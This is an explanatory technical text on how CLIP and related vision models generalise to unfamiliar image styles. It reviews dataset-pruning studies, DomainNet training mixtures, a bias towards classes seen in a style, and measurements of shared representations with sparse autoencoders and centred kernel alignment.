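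The researchers used ImageNet to decide which images to remove from LAION. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than the closest ImageNet training photograph was. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. They also added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION, so the closest training image to any test sketch was exactly as close in the resulting dataset as in ImageNet.

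This removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Judging by the scores of classifiers trained only on ImageNet, a classifier of that kind with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs (68%) should reach only about 14% on sketches. Near-copies therefore explained about 5 points of CLIP's accuracy, but not its remaining lead of 30 points. Accuracy on sketches was still 44.1% when the team removed the 12.4 million images closest to any of six test sets.

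Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted that the remaining accuracy might have come from CLIP combining photographs of dogs with sketches of other objects. Their rule deleted sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left sketches of cats and other objects in the training data.

### Removing a whole style

In a later study from the same group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed drawings altogether. They sorted the 199 million LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. Renditions include sketches, paintings, clipart and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. An image counted as natural if it kept its fine texture, even with an added filter or watermark. Tattoos on a visible arm were classed as ambiguous.

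One annotator labelled 19,000 LAION images, and the team trained classifiers on 13,000 of them to sort the rest of the collection. They set a high confidence threshold, so that 98% of the accepted validation images were classified correctly, and left out the 64% of the collection that remained ambiguous. The accepted images formed LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They cleaned the test sets in the same way because those also contained mistakes. About 10% of a hand-checked sample of DomainNet's paintings were natural images.

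They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images that differed in how many renditions they contained. The accuracies below are averages over several cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions:

| Training set | Natural images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
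| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. On most rendition tests, a model trained only on natural images reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION, and this held at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images.

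CLIP still learned something about renditions from natural images. When the team added renditions gradually, models with more natural images in their training set needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Training on natural images thus helps with renditions, provided that the model also trains on some renditions. The 17.8% figure may slightly overstate what a model can learn from natural images alone, because at 98% precision, a set of 57 million images could contain about a million that are not natural.

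### How the two removal studies fit together

The two studies' results are compatible, although the later study presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their classifiers to the most heavily pruned dataset from the earlier study, they found that it still contained about 11 million renditions. The earlier study had removed some images from certain combinations of class and rendition domain, while the later one removed the rendition domains entirely. CLIP lost little accuracy in the earlier study, but lost more than half its accuracy on renditions in the later one.

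Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation could explain why the pruned model did so well, since the model could combine what it learned from drawings of other objects with what it learned from photographs of the tested ones. The pruning study cannot confirm this, because some sketches of the tested objects would have survived the deletion. In the example above, a LAION sketch of a dog in an unusual pose, with a similarity of 0.55 to the test sketch, would have been kept. The pruned dataset may therefore have contained many sketches of dogs, and CLIP may not have needed to combine anything to recognise them.

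The LAION-Natural study also did not control which classes appeared in which style. It says the mix of objects is likely to differ between the natural images and the renditions, so replacing photographs with drawings could have changed which objects the model learned about as well as their style. To test the cat-and-dog case properly, a researcher has to know that the training data lacks one combination of class and style but includes that class in every other style and that style with every other class.

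### Four training mixtures

Kempf and colleagues built their training data so that they could control which domains and combinations it contained. They started from a base dataset of captioned images, mostly photographs. In the main experiments this was ImageNet-Captions, which has roughly half a million ImageNet images with captions assembled from their original titles, tags and descriptions. They then added the photographs from DomainNet and, depending on the experiment, images from DomainNet's five other domains.

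They chose 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing: aircraft carrier, axe, banana, barn, bed, candle, lion, mountain, necklace, penguin, pizza, saxophone, television, tractor and traffic light. They chose at random, but took at most one class from each of DomainNet's broader categories, such as mammals or furniture, and rejected classes too similar to those already chosen. Each class also had to correspond to exactly one ImageNet class.

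With sketches as the test domain, the four mixtures are as follows. The other domains take their turn in the same way.

| Mixture | Photographs, all classes | Clipart, infographs, paintings, quickdraw, all classes | Sketches of the 330 other classes | Sketches of the 15 test classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-only | yes | no | no | no |
| Domain left out | yes | yes | no | no |
| Compositional, low diversity | yes | no | yes | no |
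| Compositional, high diversity | yes | yes | yes | no |

The test is the same for all four mixtures. The model must identify sketches of the 15 classes by choosing from the full list of 345 names. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. Accuracy is averaged over classes, so every class counts equally, however many images it has. The "domain left out" mixture tests domain generalisation, and the two compositional mixtures test compositional generalisation.

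The team wrote captions for the DomainNet images from six templates, such as "a {domain} of a {class}". Half the time they filled in a word for the style, such as "sketch" or "drawing", and half the time just "image" or "picture". According to the theoretical work on captions, text that names only the object and sometimes the style should bring little benefit.

Adding domains normally adds images, so a gain could come from quantity instead of variety. The team therefore subsampled each mixture to about the same size for a given test domain, keeping the proportions between domains and classes. The natural-only mixture is used for all five test domains and is slightly smaller than the rest. The team trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder (a standard convolutional network) on each mixture and repeated the training three times. They also trained upper-bound models on data that included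 the missing combinations.

### Results in five domains

The table shows percent accuracy on the 15 test classes, averaged over the three runs. Each upper bound is for the compositional mixture directly above it.

| Mixture | Clipart | Infographs | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Domain left out | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
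| Compositional, low diversity | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Upper bound, low diversity | 37.2 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 50.3 |
| Compositional, high diversity | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| Upper bound, high diversity | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Kempf and colleagues call domain diversity essential for both kinds of generalisation. The table supports this for sketches and clipart. Training on the other drawn and painted styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the model never trained on DomainNet's sketches. Diversity made no difference for paintings when they were left out of training. Many paintings are nearly as detailed as photographs, so a model trained on photographs may already have learned most of what it needs to classify them. The gain for infographs was under two percentage points.

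The team started from the low-diversity mixture and added one domain at a time. Clipart and paintings helped most with recognising sketches, while infographs and quickdraw helped little or did slight harm. Sketches helped most with recognising clipart. This matches the connectivity theory, in which transfer depends on how much the images of two domains have in common rather than on the number of domains.

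In four of the five domains, the high-diversity compositional model reached between 63% and 83% of its upper bound, but in quickdraw, the domain of doodles, it reached 3%. A model trained on doodles of the 15 classes identified more than half of such doodles, so the difficulty lies in transferring the classes from other styles, not in recognising doodles.

The team also measured how many images of the missing combinations are needed to close the gap, adding 5% of them to the training data, then 10%, and so on. In most domains, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of images added and reached the upper bound only when all of them were included. For quickdraw, it rose logarithmically, so the first few doodles of each class helped far more than later ones.

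One pattern looks odd. Sketches of 330 classes should teach a model how sketches work, yet adding them to photographs left accuracy on the other 15 classes at 19.2%, against 19.5% without them. In the diverse mixture they lowered it from 30.1% to 28.1%. Such a small drop could be chance, since repeated runs differed by about a point, but the absence of any gain still needs explaining. (The upper bounds also fall with diversity, from 50.3% to 44.3% for sketches. When the total is fixed, each added style leaves room for fewer sketches, which is probably the reason.)

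### A bias towards classes seen in the style

Kempf and colleagues suspected a bias that was described earlier as one of the rival explanations. All 345 names are on the list at test time, and this bias would give the 330 that the model has seen as sketches an advantage over the other 15.

To test this, they replaced the training sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects that were not on the list, excluding every class that overlaps with DomainNet. The model could still learn how sketches look, but a bias towards the classes it had seen as sketches could no longer produce a wrong answer.

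Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9% in the high-diversity mixture and from 19.2% to 27.1% in the low-diversity one. The high-diversity model had now closed about 70% of the gap between the natural-only model and the upper bound of 44.3%. The same sketch style, which had brought no benefit before, now improved accuracy by several points.

The replacement also changed other things, because the new sketches came from a different collection and showed different objects. A follow-up experiment partly addressed this by keeping the ImageNet sketches in the training data throughout and varying how many of the 330 DomainNet classes also appeared as sketches. Accuracy on the test classes rose as the number of these competing classes fell, with two exceptions. It is hard to explain why removing training sketches improved sketch recognition except by a bias towards the removed classes.

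### What the bias means for quickdraw

Kempf and colleagues base their case for the sharing hypothesis on the Quickdraw domain, so it matters how much of the failure there is due to the bias. Their high-diversity model identified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen in doodle form, but only 1.7% of doodles from the other 15 classes. They conclude that the model processes doodles largely separately from other styles. New captions that never mentioned the style did not help.

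A bias towards seen classes would produce the same two numbers. Suppose a doodle of a lion has a similarity of 0.31 with "cat", 0.28 with "dog", 0.26 with "lion" and 0.09 with "tractor". The model classifies the doodle as a cat because it was trained on doodles of cats but not of lions. It has still extracted much information about the lion, possibly with features it also uses for photographs.

The model trained without any doodles helps to separate the two explanations. It cannot be biased towards classes seen as doodles, yet it identified only 4.8% of doodles. So there is a real failure to transfer, and removing the bias would probably not raise accuracy on quickdraw to the level of the other domains. But training on doodles of 330 classes made the model worse at doodles of the remaining 15, lowering accuracy from 4.8% to 1.7%. Either the bias or a separate pathway for doodles, formed when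 doodles entered the training data, could explain this drop.

Kempf and colleagues tested replacement classes only on sketches, where ImageNet-Sketch gave them a large supply. For quickdraw, a simpler test would be to let the trained model choose only among the 15 unseen classes. All are equally unfamiliar as doodles, so none has an advantage, and chance accuracy would be 6.7%. In the example above, the model would answer "lion". If accuracy rose far above chance, the model must have carried class information over to doodles that the bias then hid. If accuracy stayed near 6.7%, the information would be missing from the final embedding, as the sharing hypothesis predicts for a separate pathway.

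Even this test would need a comparison with the model trained on no doodles, using the same short list. The 15 classes come from different broad categories, and the lion is the only mammal among them, so a model could identify it from four legs and a tail.

### Other encoders, losses and base datasets

To test whether their results depend on one type of network or dataset, Kempf and colleagues repeated their clipart and sketch experiments with two transformer encoders (ViT-S-32 and Swin-T) and with the SigLIP loss. They also tried two larger base datasets of captioned web images, CC3M and CC12M. Each cell gives accuracy on clipart, then on sketches.

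| Variant | Natural-only | Domain left out | Compositional, low diversity | Compositional, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ResNet-50, CLIP loss, ImageNet-Captions) | 19.4 / 19.6 | 27.1 / 31.8 | 18.7 / 16.4 | 28.6 / 28.6 |
| ViT-S-32 encoder | 12.0 / 5.9 | 15.1 / 8.2 | 12.7 / 5.8 | 13.8 / 8.3 |
| Swin-T encoder | 17.1 / 11.3 | 20.3 / 15.2 | 17.4 / 10.4 | 22.3 / 14.0 |
| SigLIP loss | 20.4 / 19.7 | 28.1 / 26.1 | 19.2 / 16.4 | 25.7 / 27.5 |
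| CC3M as base | 32.2 / 31.5 | 31.6 / 35.1 | 28.4 / 30.5 | 35.5 / 33.6 |
| CC12M as base | 39.6 / 48.3 | 46.1 / 51.2 | 38.5 / 41.7 | 48.7 / 51.7 |

Diversity still helped, and the model with the test domain left out beat the natural-only model in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all but clipart with CC3M. Partial exposure without diversity still usually hurt, since the low-diversity compositional model did worse than the natural-only model in 10 of the 12.

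The claim that compositional generalisation can be weaker than domain generalisation is less stable. With CC12M the order reverses for both domains. The high-diversity compositional model scored 48.7% on clipart and 51.7% on sketches, against 46.1% and 51.2% when the domain was left out. The team attributes this to contamination, because CC12M already contains many sketches and clipart images, so leaving out a domain removes only DomainNet's examples of it. But contamination can't explain every such result, since the compositional model was also ahead in five of the ten comparisons that did not involve CC12M. In diverse training data, seeing some classes of a style seems about as likely to help as to hurt. A weaker claim holds in all the variants, which is that seeing hundreds of classes in a style brings surprisingly little benefit to the classes missing from it.

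The CC12M results also show how much the bias can reduce accuracy. The natural-only model reached 48.3% on sketches, no doubt because its base data included sketches. Adding DomainNet sketches of the 330 other classes lowered this to 41.7%.

### Comparison with supervised classifiers

None of this is peculiar to contrastive training. Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers with the same ResNet-50 design on the same mixtures, using class labels in place of captions. They merged the classes of ImageNet and DomainNet into a single list of 895. The table compares the two kinds of model, again in percent:

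| | Clipart | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain left out: CLIP | 27.4 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Domain left out: classifier | 30.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 | 27.4 |
| Compositional, high diversity: CLIP | 27.6 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| Compositional, high diversity: classifier | 25.0 | 28.6 | 0.7 | 22.2 |

Kempf and colleagues describe CLIP as slightly more robust overall and suggest that richer captions may be the reason. CLIP was more accurate in the tests of compositional generalisation, but when a domain was left out of training, the classifiers did better in every domain except sketches. They scored 14.5% against CLIP's 13.6% on infographs and were more than twice as accurate as CLIP on quickdraw. A network can therefore recognise an unfamiliar style without training on captions or using a contrastive loss.

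The classifiers are also biased towards seen classes. Replacing the training sketches with sketches of classes that the test doesn't use raised their accuracy from 22.2% to 30.1%. On quickdraw, a classifier trained without any doodles identified 10.1% of the test doodles, while one trained on doodles of 330 other classes identified 0.7%. The second classifier's low accuracy therefore came from its training data rather than from a limit of this type of network.

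### Grids of concepts

In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, the grid of classes and domains is nearly full, with only 15 empty cells. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied how much of the grid a network trains on. They used a supervised ResNet-50 with two output layers, one for each concept, and no captions, text encoder or contrastive training. The images are mostly synthetic, such as coloured digits, simple shapes in different sizes and rendered animals against different backgrounds.

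Each experiment combines two concepts, such as digit and colour, and is defined by the number of values each concept can take ($n$) and the number of training combinations each value appears in ($k$). The training combinations lie along the diagonal of the $n \times n$ grid of possible combinations. Value $i$ of the first concept is paired with values $i, i+1, \dots, i+k-1$ of the second, wrapping around after the last value. With $n=10$ and $k=3$, the network trains on 30 of the 100 combinations and must name both the digit and the colour in the other 70. Other properties, such as position, vary freely.

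With few values, the networks failed badly. For $n=3$ and $k=2$, they were nearly perfect on combinations from training, but their accuracy in naming digits fell by about 78% on new ones. In every dataset, the networks still named at least one of the two concepts fairly well, which suggests they relied on whichever property was easier to detect.

The team then tried four times as many images of the same combinations, but accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on new combinations. These runs are a limited test of whether more images help, because they used $n=3$ and $k=1$. When every digit comes in only one colour, a network can work out both labels from the colour alone, however many such images it sees. A run on photographs of real objects is stronger evidence because it used $k=2$, which breaks the link between the two concepts. More images brought no improvement there either.

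Training on more combinations helped. With 60,000 images of coloured digits in each case, accuracy on new combinations rose from 66.0% when the network trained on 40% of the grid to 95.1% when it trained on 80%. Increasing the number of values also helped, even when the dataset stayed the same size.

Uselis and colleagues next examined how the networks represented the images. They asked how well the sum of one vector for each concept value reproduces the representation, as in the linear factorisation described earlier. Write $f(x)$ for the representation of image $x$, $\bar f$ for the average over all images, and $u_x$ and $v_x$ for the vectors of the image's two concept values. The score is

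$$
R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_x \left\|f(x)-(u_x+v_x)\right\|^2}{\sum_x \left\|f(x)-\bar f\right\|^2}.
$$

A score of 1 means that the sums reproduce every representation exactly, and a score of 0 means that they do no better than the overall average. The team also trained new linear readouts on images from the whole grid, to find out whether the information about each concept was present at all. As the share of combinations in training grew, the networks went through three phases:

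- **Below about 10% of the grid**, the representations were entangled. Even the new readouts got less than 80% right, and accuracy on new combinations was at chance.
- **Between about 25% and 75%**, the new readouts reached 100%, but the network's own output layers reached only 60% to 80% on new combinations. $R^2$ was rising but the structure was not yet linear.
- **Above 75%**, $R^2$ exceeded 0.8, the vectors of the two concepts were close to right angles, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% on most datasets.

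In the middle phase, the representation contains the information needed to recognise a new combination, but the network still gets many combinations wrong. Similarly, a model that scores low on unseen doodles could still represent class information that the final comparison with text vectors fails to use.

The phases fit the theory that linear factorisation supports compositional generalisation, but they do not prove that factorisation causes the better accuracy. More varied training data raises both $R^2$ and accuracy, and it could raise each independently. The networks also needed far more combinations than the theoretical minimum of two per value. That minimum assumes a perfectly factorised encoder, whereas an encoder trained from scratch must first learn that structure.

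Training on nearly every combination of class and domain does not guarantee generalisation to the rest either. Kempf and colleagues' high-diversity mixture covers 2,055 of DomainNet's 2,070 combinations, over 99%, but training on it gave only 1.7% accuracy on unseen doodles. A digit keeps its shape when its colour changes, whereas a doodle of a lion loses most of the visual detail that identifies the animal in a photograph. The share of combinations in training predicts success only when the concepts are as easy to separate in the image as a digit's colour and shape.

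### One accuracy, two possible networks

Kempf and colleagues used the same encoder, training procedure and test images, and about the same amount of data, for every mixture, so the differences in accuracy are due to the mixtures. The same reasoning applies to LAION-Natural and the concept grids, with the reservations already given. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) found in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* that the training objective, not only the data, affects how well image generators combine familiar concepts.

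The experiments show that a more varied training mixture improves recognition, but not how. For example, recognition of sketches rose from 19.5% to 30.1% when the other styles were added to the photographs. One possible explanation is the sharing hypothesis, in which the network uses a single set of features for lions in photographs, paintings and clipart, and those features also respond to lions in sketches.

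Another possible network has one pathway for photographs and another for drawings. The second pathway learned about lions from clipart, because the training data contained clipart of all 345 classes. A sketch of a lion looks enough like clipart to activate this pathway, so the network classifies it correctly without using anything it learned from photographs. Clipart was among the styles that helped most with sketches. Both networks could score 30.1%, and they would differ only in whether a photograph and a clipart image of a lion activate the same neurons before the final embedding.

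## Measuring shared representations: feature overlap and centred kernel alignment

Telling these two networks apart requires comparing how a single model represents the same class in different styles. In the final embedding, Kempf and colleagues counted how many learned features two styles share. In the intermediate layers, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly the model arranges the classes relative to one another in two styles.

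### Counting shared features

The final embedding of their CLIP models has 1,024 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for features in it by rewriting each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a larger learned list, called a dictionary. Kempf and colleagues used a dictionary of 4,096 directions. For an embedding $a$, the SAE computes

$$
s = \mathrm{ReLU}(f(a)), \qquad \hat a = g(s),
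$$

where $f$ and $g$ are linear maps and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the 4,096 numbers in $s$ is the activation of one feature, and the weights of $g$ are the dictionary. Training minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}(a) = \|a-\hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|s\|_1 ,
$$

with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which drives most of them to zero.

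The team trained a separate SAE for each CLIP model, using images from CC12M and the whole DomainNet training set. They then measured overlap as follows:

1. For each image of a class in one domain, such as sketches of lions, find the 20 features with the highest activations.
2. Count how often each feature appears in these lists, and rank the features by that count.
3. Take the top $k$ features for sketches of lions and the top $k$ for photographs of lions, and calculate what percentage the two sets have in common.
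4. Repeat this for $k$ = 5, 10, 15 and 20, for all 15 test classes and for every other domain, and average the results.

If three of the top five features for sketches of lions are also among the top five for photographs, the overlap at $k=5$ is 60%.

The table shows how many percentage points the overlap rose when the training mixture was more diverse than the natural-only one. The accuracy columns give the same models' gains on the 15 test classes.

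| Mixture compared with natural-only | Clipart: overlap | Clipart: accuracy | Sketches: overlap | Sketches: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain left out | +7.1 | +6.5 | +4.1 | +2.9 |
| Compositional, high diversity | +6.9 | +9.1 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP shares more features across domains as its generalisation improves. The comparison with the natural-only mixture supports this, and clipart gained more than sketches in both overlap and accuracy. But within each style, the compositional model was the more accurate of the two diverse models and had slightly less overlap. The gains in overlap are also small, since seven points amount to about a third of a feature when $k=5$ and 1.4 features when $k=20$.

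All these figures come from models with CC12M as the base dataset. The team also tried the ImageNet-Captions models from their main experiments, but the SAE features were hard to interpret. Quickdraw therefore has no overlap score as a test domain, although the case for the sharing hypothesis depends on that domain. CC12M also already contains drawings, so the gain might be larger with a base dataset of only natural images.

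### What feature overlap can get wrong

The ranking includes every feature that is often active, even if it is unrelated to the class. If a feature for "single object on a white background" is active for both clipart and sketches of lions, it raises the overlap for lions. One could correct for this by subtracting the overlap between different classes, such as sketches of lions and clipart of tractors.

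The measure can also miss features that two styles share. Suppose the embedding of a sketched lion is the sum of two orthogonal unit vectors, one for "lion" and one for "sketch". An SAE with a feature for each would give both an activation of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "sketched lion" feature, also of unit length, would reconstruct the embedding equally well with an activation of $\sqrt 2$ and a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours merged features as long as the dictionary has room for them, and DomainNet would need only 2,070, one for each combination of class and domain. Photographs and sketches of lions would then have no lion feature in common, even though the embedding is perfectly factorised.

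Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found related failures in simulations where they knew the true features. They trained SAEs on data in which some concepts occurred together, such as 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, then tested them on new combinations, such as 1 with 3. The SAEs failed to recover the active concepts. An SAE's encoder learns a fixed mapping from activations to features, which may fail on combinations absent from its training data. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination afresh for each input. FISTA did not fix the failure when it used the SAE's own dictionary, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true one. The failure therefore came from the learned dictionaries, whose directions differed substantially from the true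 ones.

This result is a partial defence of the approach, because it places the problem in how SAEs learn their dictionaries. Activations may still be sums of a few features. Kempf and colleagues also trained their SAEs on every combination in DomainNet, including those withheld from CLIP, so the test combinations were not new to the SAEs. The SAEs may still have had poor dictionaries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues worked with simulated data and language models, and we can't check the dictionaries for CLIP directly because nobody knows the true features of its embedding.

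### The caption experiment

Kempf and colleagues had no SAE for quickdraw, so they examined its embeddings directly. In a plot of the embeddings from the high-diversity compositional model, the quickdraw doodles lay clearly apart from all other images. The researchers suspected that the captions, half of which named the style, caused this separation.

Their reasoning starts from two ways to lower the contrastive loss. The encoder can place each image close to its caption (alignment) or spread different images and captions apart (uniformity). Doodles look so unlike other images that it may be difficult to align them with a neutral caption such as "an image of a lion", which could also describe a photograph. It would be easier to move all doodles close to captions containing "doodle" or "quickdraw", even if they then matched neutral captions poorly. The doodles would then form a separate region,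 where what the model had learned about lions from other images might not apply.

To test this, the team trained CLIP again with captions that used only neutral words such as "image" and "picture". The doodles now lay much closer to the other domains in the plot, but accuracy did not improve:

| DomainNet captions | Doodles of seen classes (%) | Doodles of unseen classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half name the style | 50.7 | 1.7 |
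| None name the style | 46.2 | 0.7 |

Removing the separation did not raise accuracy. The drop from 1.7% to 0.7% may be chance, because repeated runs of the original model varied by about that much. On a slide from their conference talk, Kempf and colleagues summarise the result as better alignment without better generalisation.

The separation therefore did not cause the model's failure to recognise new classes of doodle. This agrees with the earlier theory, in which removing style information is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

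The result led Kempf and colleagues to look for separate processing in the earlier layers. A bias towards seen classes would also explain the result, since neutral captions do not change which objects the training doodles show.

### How CKA works

CKA is a way to test whether lions have the same neighbours in doodles as in photographs. For a given layer, Kempf and colleagues average the activations over all images of a class in a domain, which gives one vector per class. With $C$ classes, let $x_i$ be the vector of class $i$ in the first domain and $y_i$ its vector in the second. The similarities between classes within each domain are

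$$
K_{ij} = x_i\cdot x_j, \qquad L_{ij} = y_i\cdot y_j .
$$

CKA compares the table $K$ with the table $L$. At no point does it compare a photograph with a doodle directly. The score is

$$
\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}} ,
$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how far high values in one table coincide with high values in the other. Kempf and colleagues use its unbiased estimator. Write $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the tables with their diagonals set to zero, and $k_i$ and $l_i$ for the sums of their $i$-th rows. Then

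$$
\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{C(C-3)}\left(\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}+\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\sum_i l_i}{(C-1)(C-2)}-\frac{2}{C-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right).
$$

The first sum is larger when pairs of classes are similar in both domains. The other two terms correct for the general level of the similarities, so that a class close to every other class does not inflate the score. The formula needs at least four classes.

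Take cats, dogs, cars and trucks. Suppose that a layer groups photographs by kind, with the vector $(1,0)$ for cats and dogs and $(0,1)$ for cars and trucks. Off the diagonal, $K$ is 1 for cat with dog and for car with truck, and 0 for the rest. Each pair appears twice in the table, so the first sum in $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)$ is 4. Every row sums to 1, and

$$
\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)=\tfrac14\left(4+\tfrac{4\cdot 4}{3\cdot 2}-4\right)=\tfrac23 .
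$$

If the layer groups sketches in the same way, $L$ equals $K$ and CKA is 1. If it instead groups the sketch of a cat with that of a car, and dog with truck, no pair is similar in both domains. The first sum is then 0 and the rest stays the same:

$$
\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\tfrac14\left(0+\tfrac{4\cdot 4}{3\cdot 2}-4\right)=-\tfrac13 , \qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{-1/3}{2/3}=-0.5 .
$$

There are three ways to divide four classes into pairs. One matches the photographs and scores 1, while the other two score −0.5, so a random grouping of the sketches scores 0 on average. The conventional estimator, which keeps the diagonal, would give 1, 0 and 0 here, an average of 0.33 for unrelated groupings, because it counts each class's similarity to itself as agreement. Kempf and colleagues took the unbiased estimator from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), which uses it for another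 reason, to compute CKA in small batches when a whole dataset's activations do not fit in memory.

### What leaves the score unchanged

With four classes, CKA depends only on three sums from each domain. The classes can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each sum adds the two within-pair similarities for one split. For the photographs, the sum is 2 when cat is paired with dog and car with truck, and 0 for each of the other two splits. CKA is the correlation between the three sums from one domain and the three from the other.

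Suppose the same vector, say $(2,0)$, is added to every sketch in the domain where the classes are grouped as in the photographs. Cats and dogs move to $(3,0)$, and cars and trucks to $(2,1)$. The similarity is now 9 between cat and dog, 5 between car and truck, and 6 for every mixed pair. The three sums each rise by 12, from 2, 0 and 0 to 14, 12 and 12, so their correlation with the photographs' sums is still 1.

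This holds for any number of classes. Adding a vector $v$ to every class changes $K_{ij}$ by $v\cdot x_i + v\cdot x_j + v\cdot v$. Each part of this change depends on at most one of the two classes, so the correction terms in HSIC remove it. Shifting a whole domain by any distance therefore has no effect on its CKA with another domain. The caption experiment moved the doodles towards the other images, but if it moved them all by the same vector, their CKA with the other domains did not change.

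CKA is also unaffected if one domain's vectors are rotated. Suppose the layer represents photographed animals as $(1,0)$ and photographed vehicles as $(0,1)$, but swaps these vectors for sketches. The pairwise similarities are the same in both domains, so CKA is 1. But a readout that learned from photographs to identify animals by the first coordinate would label every sketched animal a vehicle. CKA therefore measures shared representational structure rather than shared features, and even a perfect score does not guarantee that a classifier trained on one domain will work on the other.

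### The layer-by-layer results

Kempf and colleagues computed CKA for every pair of domains at 21 points in the ResNet-50 image encoder, from the first activations through its 16 main blocks to the pooling layer that produces the final embedding. They used the model trained on neutral captions, whose doodles lay among the other images in the plot. (They describe computing a score for each class and averaging, but their formula gives a single score for a whole set of classes.)

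Quickdraw was the domain least similar to the others. The gap was wider for the 15 unseen classes than for the 330 classes the model had seen as doodles. The pattern was the same when the team replaced the dot product with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives more weight to the closest neighbours.

The sharing hypothesis predicts the wider gap for unseen classes, since training can align the doodles and photographs of a seen class even without shared processing. Near the output, though, a low score is partly another measure of low accuracy, because doodles of lions that the model confuses with other things will have the wrong neighbours.

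In the early layers, a low score may only reflect how the images look. Doodles are thin black lines on white, so any filter that responds to colour or texture will arrange their classes differently from those of photographs. The upper-bound models would be a good comparison, because they trained on doodles of the test classes and learned to recognise them. If quickdraw's CKA with the other domains were equally low in those models, a low score could not be what prevents recognition.

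The choice of classes also affects the score. The 15 test classes come from different broad categories, so few of them form obvious groups like those in the four-class example. The score therefore depends on weaker similarities, such as whether a lion is closer to a penguin than to a bed. To separate this effect from the effect of the classes being unseen, one could take 15 seen classes from equally diverse categories and check whether the gap widens for them too.

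Fifteen classes also give only 105 pairs to compare. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared models on ImageNet and found that most variants of CKA became stable at 10,000 images, while one that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. Kempf and colleagues average over many images per class, which removes much of the noise from each vector but does not increase the number of classes. The unbiased estimator removes the systematic error that comes from having so few classes, but not the random error.

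Comparing two datasets in one network is less common than comparing two networks on one dataset. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024) makes a similar comparison between datasets, using networks that estimate a person's pulse from video, and warns that incidental differences between the data may dilute the result. Averaging by class reduces this problem because row $i$ then represents the same class of object in both domains. It does not remove differences correlated with style, such as lions appearing whole in doodles but often as heads in photographs.

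### Objections to CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*, showed that one can change CKA a great deal without substantially changing what a network does. In the four-class example, each vector could have a third coordinate that is 2 for sketches of cats and cars, perhaps because artists tend to shade them more heavily, and 0 for all other images. The similarity between the sketched cat and the sketched car would then rise from 0 to 4. The sums for the three pairings would become 2, 4 and 0, which have zero correlation with the photographs' 2, 0 and 0, so CKA would fall from 1 to 0. It falls this far because the third coordinate varies more than the class does. But that coordinate is irrelevant to the task, and a readout for animals that uses only the first two coordinates would classify every sketch as before.

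This objection applies directly to quickdraw, where the low score might come from such extra variation on top of good class features. However, CKA has passed a test that several older measures failed. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights should be most similar at corresponding layers, and linear CKA reliably matches these layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA to the comparison of neural networks, also found that it identifies related layers in networks of different designs. These results make CKA a reasonable choice, but matching layers is a different task from judging whether two styles share class features.

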